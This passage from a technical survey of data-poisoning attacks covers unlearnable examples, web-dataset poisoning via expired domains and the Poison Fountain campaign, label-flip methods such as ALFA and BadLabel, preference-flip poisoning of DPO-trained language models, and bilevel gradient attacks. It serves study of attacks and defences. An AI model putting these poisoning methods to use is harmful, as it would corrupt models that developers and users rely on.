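Two attacks with the same λ may not be comparable. An attacker who reaches 50% by adding samples leaves all 10,000 clean ones, while an attacker who alters existing samples leaves 5,000. Some of the damage in the second case comes from having less clean data. To separate that from the damage caused by the poisoned samples, an experimenter has to train another model on only the remaining clean samples.

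### Unlearnable examples

In the extreme case, an attacker slightly alters every training image and keeps every label correct. Researchers call the altered images "unlearnable examples". They are mostly meant to protect people who publish photographs or artwork. These people can alter their images before publishing them, so that a company that trains on them without permission gets a poor model.

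The alterations give the model an easier way to predict the label than recognising what is in the picture. Error-minimising noise, an influential method from 2021, is one example.

1. The owner trains a surrogate model on the images.
2. They adjust the noise on each image, within the feasible set, to reduce the surrogate's loss on the correct label.
3. They repeat both steps until the noise is a reliable cue to the label.

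In symbols, the owner solves

minimise over w and δ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ),

where δᵢ is the noise added to image xᵢ. It may seem strange for an attacker to lower the training loss. But once a model can get a low loss from the noise, it has little left to learn from the picture. Li and colleagues measured how far a network's weights moved during training and found much smaller changes on images with effective noise than on clean ones. Ordinary test images don't contain the noise, so the model does badly on them.

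*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) attributes the leading explanation to Yu and colleagues, who found in 2022 that a linear classifier could separate the noise patterns by class almost perfectly. Neural networks easily learn such simple cues.

In 2022, Lu and colleagues applied error-minimising noise to every CIFAR-10 training image and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.0% to 19.9%, where guessing would give 10%. When they altered only 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9%. Simple image processing could also remove the effect. In a comparison of methods from 2021 to 2023, Huang and colleagues got 32.5% accuracy after training on images with this noise. When they converted the images to greyscale and compressed them heavily, they got 82.1%, almost the same as from clean images processed in the same way.

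Newer methods do more damage to networks that start from random weights. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports 12.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But many developers start from a pretrained network, which has already learned to recognise objects from other images. Li and colleagues found that older protections mostly failed against such networks. One of them, TUE, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 10.7%, but a pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 82.7%, compared with 84.1% on clean data.

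Their own method, BAIT, trains the noise to override the image's content. If the owner adds the "dog" noise to a photograph of a cat, the surrogate should classify it as a dog. BAIT reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.4%, but only when every image carried the noise. The table gives their results for the pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent. GUE is an earlier method, from 2024.

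| Share of images altered | Clean remainder alone | Error-minimising noise | GUE | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| 90% | 67.6 | 77.3 | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| 100% | – | 61.8 | 23.2 | 14.4 |

When 10% of the images were clean, accuracy with BAIT rose from 14.4% to 71.9%. This was higher than the 67.6% the network reached when trained on the clean images alone, so the altered images still helped it learn, and the owner would have lowered accuracy further by withholding them.

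Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained from scratch. When 80% of the images were altered, accuracy was 77.4% from training on the clean remainder alone and between 85.7% and 88.1% with the altered images included, although they describe accuracy with and without the altered images as similar. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) also reports that existing methods protect less when only part of the data is altered. For most proportions of altered data, the paper's own method brings accuracy closest to that of the clean remainder, so the model learns almost nothing from the altered images.

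*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a contrary result. A model trained on a half-altered CIFAR-10 set reached 69.7% accuracy, while one trained on the clean half alone reached 91.2%, so adding the altered images lowered accuracy by more than 21 points. If other researchers can reproduce this, partial protection may be more useful than the other results suggest.

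Protection can also fail when every image is protected. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who has some unprotected images similar to the protected ones and can use the same protection tool. That person runs the unprotected images through the tool and trains a model on the before-and-after pairs to reverse the change. With 4,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 92.9% and 93.9% for all nine protections tested, compared with 94.0% on clean data. For seven of the nine, 500 pairs were enough to exceed 93%.

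### Is this the same attack?

The terminology is confusing because researchers use "availability attack" for both, as Wang and colleagues note. Researchers also disagree about who the attacker is. Huang and colleagues call the owner who alters the images the attacker, while *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* treats the alteration as a defence and training on the images as the attack.

The two problems are mathematically very close, since in both someone chooses poisoned samples P to maximise the trained model's loss on clean data. Lu and colleagues show that the difference is the victim's training data, which is the clean set and P together in ordinary poisoning but P alone for unlearnable examples. A fully altered dataset therefore meets the definition of indiscriminate poisoning, as a clean-label attack with λ = 100%, whatever the owner's motive.

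The resemblance weakens once the victim has some clean data. Most of these methods then have an effect closer to removing samples than to poisoning them, and often a smaller one. Lu and colleagues also tested error-minimising noise as an ordinary poison by adding altered images at ε = 3%. ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points, about as little as it lost to label flipping. A likely reason is that the images' real features predict the label across the whole set, while the noise predicts it only for the altered images, so the model still gains by learning the real features.

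A collapse to 14% accuracy is therefore not evidence of what an attacker could do with a few per cent of the data.

### How poisoned samples reach real training sets

What an attacker can change depends on how they reach the training set. User feedback mostly lets them add samples. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations with its users and picked up offensive statements from them. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on recommendation systems in which fake users submit ratings to promote a product or to make the recommendations worse overall.

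Annotators and people who tag images control the labels. Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to manipulate Google's image search. A hired annotator could also flip labels without altering the images.

In federated learning, phones or other devices train on their own data and send model updates to a central server. An attacker who controls a device can change its inputs and labels, and can also send a false update without poisoning any data. Goldblum and colleagues point out that such an attacker usually controls only a small share of the total data. But some systems encrypt individual updates for privacy, which prevents the server from screening them.

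The web is the largest route, and it can be cheap. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, studied image datasets that their publishers distribute as lists of web addresses and captions. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and choose which images later downloaders receive. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images. The buyer can alter existing samples by replacing the images, but not the captions, without breaking into anyone's database.

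This is still far below the 3% that Lu and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Reaching 3% would take about 300 times as many images, and the cost per image would probably rise as the attacker ran out of cheap domains. Carlini and colleagues described a second route, through datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. An attacker who edits a page just before the snapshot can get false text into the dataset even if moderators soon reverse the edit.

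Unwanted text gets into these collections. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the disinformation research group DFRLab audited the web archive Common Crawl and found material from the Pravda propaganda network, along with signs that language models had absorbed some of it. Propaganda is meant to spread particular claims, so this is not indiscriminate poisoning, but an indiscriminate attacker could get text in the same way.

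The Poison Fountain campaign, begun in January 2026, aims to make models worse in general. Its anonymous organisers describe themselves as AI industry insiders. They ask website owners to add hidden links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data, including code with logic errors that still passes syntax checks. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the participants have given up on regulation and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI development. The terms "dirty-label" and "clean-label" don't fit this kind of poison well, because a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and that word serves as the label.

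*AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, an account of The Register's reporting, traces the idea behind Poison Fountain to an Anthropic paper of October 2025. *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025) summarised that paper as showing that a few hundred documents can poison even the biggest models. But the experiment planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It didn't test whether a few hundred files of broken code would make a model worse at programming. There is no public evidence so far that Poison Fountain has damaged any model.

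## Label-flip attacks

An attacker who controls only the labels must choose which samples to relabel and, with more than two classes, which wrong label to give each one. These choices determine whether a given number of flips leaves a classifier almost unharmed or reduces it to guessing. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2015) gives the example of an attacker with an account on a spam filter that learns from its users' reports.

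### Random, class-to-class and adversarial flips

In a random flip, the attacker picks a sample at random and gives it a random wrong label. In a class-to-class flip, the attacker relabels some samples of one class as another, such as a share of the cats as dogs. Dahme's relabelling of trucks as cars was a class-to-class flip. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also describes instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a flip depends on the input as well as its class. This noise imitates the errors of honest annotators, who make most of their mistakes on hard cases.

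In an adversarial flip attack, the attacker looks for the set of flips that does the most damage. Let y be the correct labels of the n training samples, z the labels after the attack, and f_z the classifier that the victim trains on z. An attacker who can flip at most L labels solves

maximise over z: error of f_z on new data, with zᵢ ≠ yᵢ for at most L samples.

The attacker can't directly measure the error on new data, so Xiao and colleagues replace it with the loss of f_z on the training inputs with their original labels, plus the usual penalty on complexity.

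### A worked example

Suppose a two-class classifier divides its inputs into 100 cells, each with 100 training samples, and gives every input the majority label of the training samples in its cell. Each cell contains only one class, all 10,000 labels are correct before the attack, and new inputs are equally likely to fall in any cell. The attacker can corrupt 300 samples, or 3% of the training set.

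| What the attacker does | Cells that change their answer | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 3 labels in every cell | 0 | 0% |
| Flips all 100 labels in each of 3 cells | 3 | 3% |
| Flips 51 labels in each of 5 cells, with 45 flips left over | 5 | 5% |
| Adds 101 wrongly labelled samples to each of 2 cells, with 98 left over | 2 | 2% |

Spreading the flips evenly does nothing, because every cell still has 97 correct labels and 3 wrong ones. Random flips would also put about three wrong labels in each cell, and the chance of any cell getting the 51 needed for a majority is negligible.

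Concentrating the flips works much better. In a cell with 100 correct labels, 51 flips are enough to change the majority, because each flip removes a vote for the correct label and adds one for the wrong label. An attacker who adds samples instead needs 101, because all 100 correct labels remain.

Without the rounding, an attacker who flips a fraction η of the labels can cause an error of 2η. Xiao and colleagues cite a theoretical result of the same form, that no learning method can guarantee an error below 2η on every problem when an attacker corrupts a fraction η of the training set. They also cite a bound of η/(1 − η), which they describe as one for random noise, although it comes from a 1993 paper on malicious errors. This second bound equals the poisoning ratio ε when η is the poisoned share. It matches the last row of the table, where adding 3% would cause an error of 3% if part of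 a cell could be turned.

### Attacks on support vector machines

Most of the early research on adversarial flips attacked the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. It computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The first term favours a wide margin, and C sets the balance between it and the second term, the hinge loss. This loss is zero for a sample well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily the further the sample lies on the wrong side. A flipped sample deep inside its original class therefore has a large loss, which the SVM can reduce by moving its boundary. Many SVMs also use a kernel, a measure of similarity between samples that allows the boundary to curve. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, each training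 sample mostly affects predictions for nearby inputs.

To be certain of finding the best flips, an attacker would have to train a new SVM for every combination. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, started such a search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Choosing flips one at a time based on the current classifier doesn't solve it either, because each flip can change the classifier and therefore how useful the next flip is.

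Attackers therefore use heuristics, which look for good sets of flips but aren't guaranteed to find the best. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) presented an early one that works by trial and error.

1. The attacker trains an SVM on the correct labels and notes which samples it classifies confidently.
2. They draw a random boundary. They favour flips of confidently classified samples that this random boundary also puts in the right class. Flipping such samples in both classes tends to rotate the SVM's boundary.
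3. They retrain on the flipped labels and measure the error.
4. They repeat this with new random boundaries and keep the set of flips that caused the most error.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert took a more direct approach in 2012 with their adversarial label flip attack (ALFA). They look for labels that the original SVM would consider badly wrong but that a new SVM could fit well. If the victim's SVM fits those labels, it has to disagree with the original one. In symbols, the attacker minimises

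(loss of the new SVM on z) − (loss of the original SVM on z),

where the first term includes the penalty ½‖w‖². To make this manageable, ALFA lets each sample be partly flipped, with a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1. It then alternates between two easier problems. With the SVM held fixed, it chooses the weights that lower the objective most within the budget. With the weights held fixed, it retrains the SVM. At the end, the attacker flips the labels with the largest weights.

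In the first round, this rule selects the samples that are on the correct side of the original boundary and furthest from it. Later rounds account for the victim's reaction. ALFA usually settled within 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds on 300 samples.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with simpler strategies on artificial two-dimensional data, flipping 20 of 100 training labels. In one dataset a straight line separates the classes, and in the other a parabola does. The table gives error rates on 800 test points.

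| Data and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest to boundary | Furthest from boundary | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Random flips raised the error by at most 5.3 points, while ALFA raised it by 20 to 36 points. The difference was largest for the RBF SVM on the parabolic data, where flipping the furthest samples raised the error little more than flipping random ones. With an RBF kernel, flipping distant samples can cause misclassifications near those samples without moving the rest of the boundary.

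The same pattern appeared on ten real datasets, with 200 training samples each. On many of them, ALFA needed only 20 flips (10% of the labels) to raise an RBF SVM's error rate to 50%, which is no better than guessing on a balanced two-class test. Flipping the furthest samples sometimes pushed the error above 50%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert regard this as a worse result for the attacker, because a user could reverse the classifier's answers.

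The number of flips needed to reach 50% also grew with the size of the training set. For linear SVMs it grew in proportion, so the required percentage stayed roughly the same, but for RBF SVMs the percentage rose too.

The 2015 paper added two more methods and revised the earlier ones. One new method treats labels as continuous numbers, follows the gradient of the loss, and turns the largest changes into flips one at a time. The other, called correlated clusters, starts from random single flips and grows them into groups, trying random changes and keeping those that raise the error most. It was often the strongest attack but took much more computing time. It raised an RBF SVM's error on parabolic data from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 10% of 200 labels.

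On five real datasets, flipping 20% of the labels with any of the four methods raised the error to nearly 50%. With random, nearest-first or furthest-first flips, the error barely reached 30%. Furthest-first flips were fairly effective against linear SVMs, which supports the explanation above about distant flips and RBF kernels.

These results also go against a standard recommendation to use bounded kernels, such as RBF, which earlier theory favoured because they limit how much an extreme input can influence the SVM. Xiao and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't help when the attacker changes only the labels. A curved boundary may even be easier to bend with well-placed flips.

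*Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) describes a modified SVM that Biggio and colleagues designed on the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that it resisted random flips, but that ALFA, which chooses the labels to flip, still harmed it badly.

The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and the SVM's settings, and could flip any label as easily as any other. The datasets were small, with at most 500 training samples. The experiments show how much the choice of flips matters for SVMs, but their error rates are weak evidence of what would happen with larger datasets or an attacker who sees only part of the data.

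### Random flips on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* gives more recent figures for random flips on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), which each have ten classes. The researchers took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each dataset, then gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. The table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points.

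| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
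| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In only one of the 18 results was the added error larger than the share of labels flipped. That was the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST, which lost 5.15 points of accuracy when 5% of the labels were flipped.

The random forest's drops in accuracy are too small to interpret individually. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and the researchers used a single random seed. Noise probably explains why the forest seems to do better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of its labels flipped than with 5%. The gap between the forest and the linear models is much larger and appears on both datasets.

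The linear SVM's losses do not necessarily conflict with the 2012 results, where random flips hardly affected some SVMs. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite a proof that the hinge loss is not robust to random flips, meaning that training on noisy labels can give a different error rate from training on clean ones. The size of the difference depends on the data. A straight line with a wide margin can tolerate a few scattered label errors more easily than a model that has to separate ten kinds of clothing using 784 pixel values.

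### Why forests and deep networks tolerate random flips

Logistic regression and linear SVMs use the same weights for every input. A mislabelled image far on the wrong side of the boundary has a large loss, and training on it shifts the weights used for every other prediction.

In a random forest, each tree (the MNIST experiments used 100) trains on a different random sample of the images and considers random subsets of their features. A tree may memorise a wrong label and misclassify a few similar images, but different trees tend to make these errors on different images, so the errors mostly cancel out when the trees vote.

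Deep networks can also memorise wrong labels, but they still learn a general rule if the correct label is the most common one for each kind of image. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are randomly flipped to wrong ones, 60% of the cats are still labelled "cat" and only about 4% carry each of the other labels.

In the often-cited 2017 paper *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every clean one and still got test accuracy above 90%. Random labels are right one time in ten, so the correct label stayed slightly ahead, with about 11 correct labels for every 10 of each wrong one. The attacker in this test also only added samples and left the clean ones unchanged.

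Altering existing labels on harder images does more damage. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a variant of ResNet-18. Its accuracy peaked at 79.9% during training but averaged only 64.8% over the last ten passes through the data. Networks tend to fit correctly labelled images first and memorise the wrong labels later, so much of their tolerance depends on stopping training at the right time.

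### BadLabel and other structured flips

The BadLabel attack chooses label flips for deep networks with many classes. The attacker trains a network on the clean data and keeps a score for every combination of image and class. After each pass over the data, the attacker lowers the scores of the classes that the network gives a low probability for each image. After 120 passes, the attacker takes the images with the lowest scores and gives each one its lowest-scoring class. The flipped images are therefore ones that are easy for the network to classify, and their new labels are ones that it gave a low probability throughout training.

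These images tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes and close to one another, so the wrong labels form clusters. This is similar to concentrating flips in a few cells. The table shows the network's best accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 during ordinary training.

| Labels flipped | Random | Class-to-class | Instance-dependent | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 | 88.0 | 85.4 | 76.8 |
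| 40% | 79.9 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 58.8 |
| 60% | 69.8 | – | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| 80% | 43.0 | – | 55.3 | 17.8 |

Structured label flips do not always do more damage than random ones. Class-to-class flips did less, and flips that depended on the image did about the same at flip rates up to 60%.

BadLabel's advantage over random flips is also smaller if the victim doesn't stop training at the best point. With 40% of labels flipped, BadLabel lowered the best accuracy reached during training by 21 points more than random flips did. By the end of training the gap was only 9 points, because the network had memorised many of the random errors too. Finding the point of best accuracy requires checking the test set throughout training, which a victim with no clean data couldn't do.

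Lu and colleagues' similar network reached 95% accuracy on clean data. The accuracies under BadLabel are close to that figure multiplied by the share of labels that stayed correct, which gives 76%, 57%, 38% and 19%. This is probably because the network learned the false labels as a rule and applied them to similar test images. If so, BadLabel resembles the attacker who flips all 100 labels in a cell. An attacker who could flip just over half the labels in each cluster might do more damage with the same number of flips.

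BadLabel also defeats many methods for training on noisy labels. These methods often treat samples with a high loss as suspicious, because networks usually fit correct labels first. With BadLabel, the network fitted the wrong labels first. One method, DivideMix, reached 95.1% accuracy with 40% random flips but only 58.4% with BadLabel. Zhang and colleagues' modified version reached 86.7%.

There were exceptions at the lowest rate tested, 20% of labels flipped. The ProMix method still reached 95.0% under BadLabel, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the RoG method did better with BadLabel than with random flips. The tests don't show what BadLabel would do at a rate of a few per cent.

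### Flipped rows in tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model for tables of data, are trained in advance on many other tables. The user gives the model labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to classify, and it predicts the missing labels without training on the user's examples. Flipping labels in the context is not strictly training-set poisoning, but the context serves the same purpose as a training set.

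Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested how well two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, distinguish benign network traffic from malicious traffic. The context had 2,000 rows, half from each class, and the attacker relabelled some of the malicious rows as benign. The figures are means over five runs with 1,000 test rows each.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | TabPFN-2.5 accuracy | TabICL accuracy |
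|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| N-BaIoT | 20% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

Flip rates up to 10% had very little effect. At 20%, TabICL lost more than 11 points, and its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points on CIC-IDS2017. TabPFN-2.5 lost about one point or less. If the 20% refers to the whole context, as it does in Nassiri and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the attacker relabelled 400 of the 1,000 malicious rows. Most malicious rows then still had the right label, which may be why TabPFN-2.5 lost so little.

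All the flips went in one direction, so the added errors were probably mostly missed attacks. For an intrusion detector, that can make an 11-point fall more serious than it sounds.

Nassiri and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees, on clean labels as a control. Its accuracy stayed at 99.8%, but this isn't evidence that XGBoost resists label flips. Both datasets were also easy, with almost perfect accuracy on clean labels, and a harder task might leave less room for error.

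### Flipped preferences in language-model training

Developers often train language models on human preferences. An annotator sees two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to give the preferred answers. A label flip here swaps the preferred and rejected answers.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how many flips an attacker needs to make DPO produce a particular model. They studied a simplified language model, called log-linear, that scores each answer with a fixed list of features multiplied by adjustable weights θ. For one comparison, let d be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The loss is

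−log σ(m), with m = β(d·θ) + a constant,

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting of DPO. The gradient of this loss is −(1 − σ(m))βd. After the flip it becomes σ(m)βd. The difference is exactly βd, whatever the current weights are.

So each flip shifts the total gradient by a fixed amount, and the attacker can calculate that amount before training starts. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the weights θ†. If g† is the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, the shifts have to cancel g†. Yang and colleagues limit each answer's features to length 1, so d has length at most 2 and one flip can contribute at most 2β. This gives a lower bound:

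number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β).

With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 30, for example, the attacker needs at least 150 flips. They may need many more, or no set of flips may work, because the shifts must also point in the right directions. In an ordinary deep network, the effect of a flip generally changes as the weights change, so the bound doesn't apply directly to deployed large language models.

Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In a test with 50 comparisons, they built the target from 7 flips, and both methods found exactly those 7. The test shows that the methods can find a small set of flips when one exists, but not that an attacker could reach an arbitrary bad model with so few.

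This attack is targeted, even though it may change many of the model's answers. The attacker succeeds if the trained model comes close to the chosen one, whether or not its answers are worse in general. The chosen model might, for example, recommend one company's products and answer everything else well. An indiscriminate attacker could use the same method by choosing a model that answers badly in general.

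*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, makes this distinction explicit. It defines a general attacker who can flip any set of at most K comparisons, and treats an attacker who aims to produce a chosen model as a special case. An attacker who flips preferences only to make the model worse falls under the general definition.

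## Bilevel attacks: optimising the poisoned samples

An attacker who flips labels has only a few choices for each sample. An attacker who adds new samples can also choose their inputs, and even a small grey image of a digit has 784 pixel values to set. The attacker can't try every combination, and guessing is unreliable because the damage depends on how the samples change the victim's model during training. A bilevel attack works out that change and uses it to improve the poisoned samples in small steps.

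### Two nested problems

The attacker solves one optimisation problem, and the victim solves another inside it:

maximise over P: L(V, w*(P)),

where w*(P) is the w that minimises L(S ∪ P, w).

As before, S is the clean training set, P is the set of at most ε|S| poisoned samples and V is the attacker's clean validation set. L(D, w) is the loss of a model with weights w on a dataset D, and S ∪ P is the combined set of clean and poisoned samples. The inner problem is the victim's minimisation, and the outer problem is the attacker's maximisation.

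The notation implies that training has a single outcome. If several sets of weights fit the data equally well, the attacker has to assume which one the victim will reach. In an "optimistic" formulation, the attacker assumes it will be the one that suits them best. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) tests a method of this kind on a regression model with 100 training points. The attacker shifts the values the model is trained to predict, within a total budget, and the poisoning also works on test data that the attacker didn't use.

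To improve P by gradient ascent, the attacker needs to know how a small change to a poisoned sample would change the validation loss. But L(V, w) depends only on V and w. If w stays fixed, changing the poison has no effect on it, and the gradient is zero. The poison does damage only by changing the weights that training produces, so the attacker has to use the chain rule:

effect of P on the validation loss = (effect of w* on the validation loss) × (effect of P on w*).

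The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second is harder to compute, because it describes how the result of a whole training run would change if one sample were slightly different.

Lu and colleagues tested an attack that ignored the victim's response to the poison by keeping the victim's weights frozen throughout. On MNIST, this poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.05 points and of a small neural network by 0.02. When they updated the weights 20 times for every step of the attack, the drops were 2.79 and 1.50 points.

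### A worked example with one poisoned point

Suppose the victim fits a line through the origin, y = wx, to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) by least squares. The slope is exactly 1. The attacker can add one point with the label −1 and choose its input x. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ divided by the sum of the squares xᵢ², so it becomes

w*(x) = (1 + 4 − x) / (1 + 4 + x²) = (5 − x) / (5 + x²).

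The table gives the slope for several choices of x. Its last column is the mean squared error on the two clean points, which also serve as the validation set.

| Poisoned input x | Slope | Error on clean points |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 10.5 | −0.05 | 2.74 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 2.55 |

The poisoned point does the most damage near x = 10.5, not at the most extreme input. A point at x = 100 dominates the fit, but a line from the origin passes through it with a slope of only −0.01. At 10.5, the point is far enough out to outweigh the clean points but close enough that fitting it requires a steeper downward slope.

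The starting point matters too. An attacker who starts at x = 2 and keeps moving in whichever direction raises the error will reach 10.5. One who starts at x = −2 will move left instead, because the slope falls from 0.78 towards 0 as x becomes more negative, and the error will approach 2.50 without ever reaching 2.74. Bilevel attacks on real models have the same weakness, since gradient ascent can settle on a local maximum.

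### Implicit differentiation

The oldest of the gradient methods relies on a property of finished training: at the minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the attacker moves a poisoned sample slightly, the weights have to shift by just enough to make the gradient zero again. This gives an equation for the shift:

H · (change in w* per change in x) + M = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and measures how the training loss gradient changes as the weights move. M measures how that same gradient changes as the poisoned input moves. The attacker solves for the shift in the weights, −H⁻¹M, and multiplies it by g, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights. This gives the full gradient, −gH⁻¹M.

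In the worked example, with the training loss written as half the sum of squared errors, H is 5 + x² and M is 2wx + 1. At x = 2, where w = 1/3, H is 9 and M is 7/3, so the slope changes by about −0.26 for each unit of x. Moving the point from 2 to 2.1 should lower the slope by 0.026, and refitting the line gives a fall of 0.025. The attacker can predict the effect of a small move without retraining.

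Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied this idea to SVMs.

1. The attacker copies a training sample from the class under attack and flips its label, which stays fixed from then on.
2. They retrain the SVM with this sample included.
3. They use the optimality conditions to compute how moving the sample would change the loss on validation data.
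4. They move the sample a small distance in the direction that raises the loss most, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

The attack was tested on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs shown in detail, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The optimisation gradually made the image look like the class of its false label. A 7 labelled as a 1, for example, lost the bend in its lower stroke. Over repeated random splits, the error rose steadily as more poisoned images were added, but it varied a lot from run to run.

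The method assumes that the solution changes smoothly. An SVM's boundary depends only on samples that lie on its margin or on the wrong side of it. The equations hold only while no sample enters or leaves these groups, so the attacker has to take small steps. If the starting sample is too close to the region of its false class, it can end up outside the margin on that class's side, where it has no influence, and the search stops.

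A linear SVM also differs from the least-squares line in that the validation loss can keep rising as the poisoned point moves further away. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to limit how far the point could move, and in a two-dimensional test it ended in a corner of the permitted box. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) found that without such limits, gradient attacks tend to produce outliers that the victim can filter out before training.

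Neural networks are a bigger obstacle. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that for a model with p weights, computing and inverting H takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². For the convolutional network they used, with more than 450,000 weights, H would have over 200 billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids building H by solving Hv = g through repeated products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. But the formula still requires training to have reached its minimum with high accuracy, and developers usually stop training a deep network well before that.

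### Back-gradient optimisation

Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the finished model with a fixed number of training steps. Under gradient descent, each step is a simple formula:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (gradient of the training loss at wₜ),

where η is the step size. The gradient depends on the poisoned sample, so the final weights are a long chain of formulas that contain it, and the attacker can differentiate through the chain. This is known as unrolling.

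Differentiating through only a few training steps saves time but leaves an error. For the worked example at x = 2, with w starting at 0 and η = 0.05, three steps give a slope change of −0.16 per unit of x, while ten give −0.256, close to the exact −0.259. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) prove in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that, under suitable conditions near the minimum, unrolling infinitely many steps gives the same answer as implicit differentiation.

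Unrolling normally requires the attacker to store the weights from every step. The back-gradient attack avoids this by running gradient descent in reverse from the final weights to recover the earlier ones. It therefore assumes that the victim's training updates are smooth and that the attacker can retrace them. It doesn't need an inverse Hessian or a fully trained model. For the simpler models, 60 to 100 steps were enough, and a network with ten hidden neurons needed 200.

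The attack worked well on small problems. On Spambase, with 100 training emails, it raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The error of the small network rose to 25%. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, poisoned images making up less than 6% of the training data nearly doubled the error of logistic regression.

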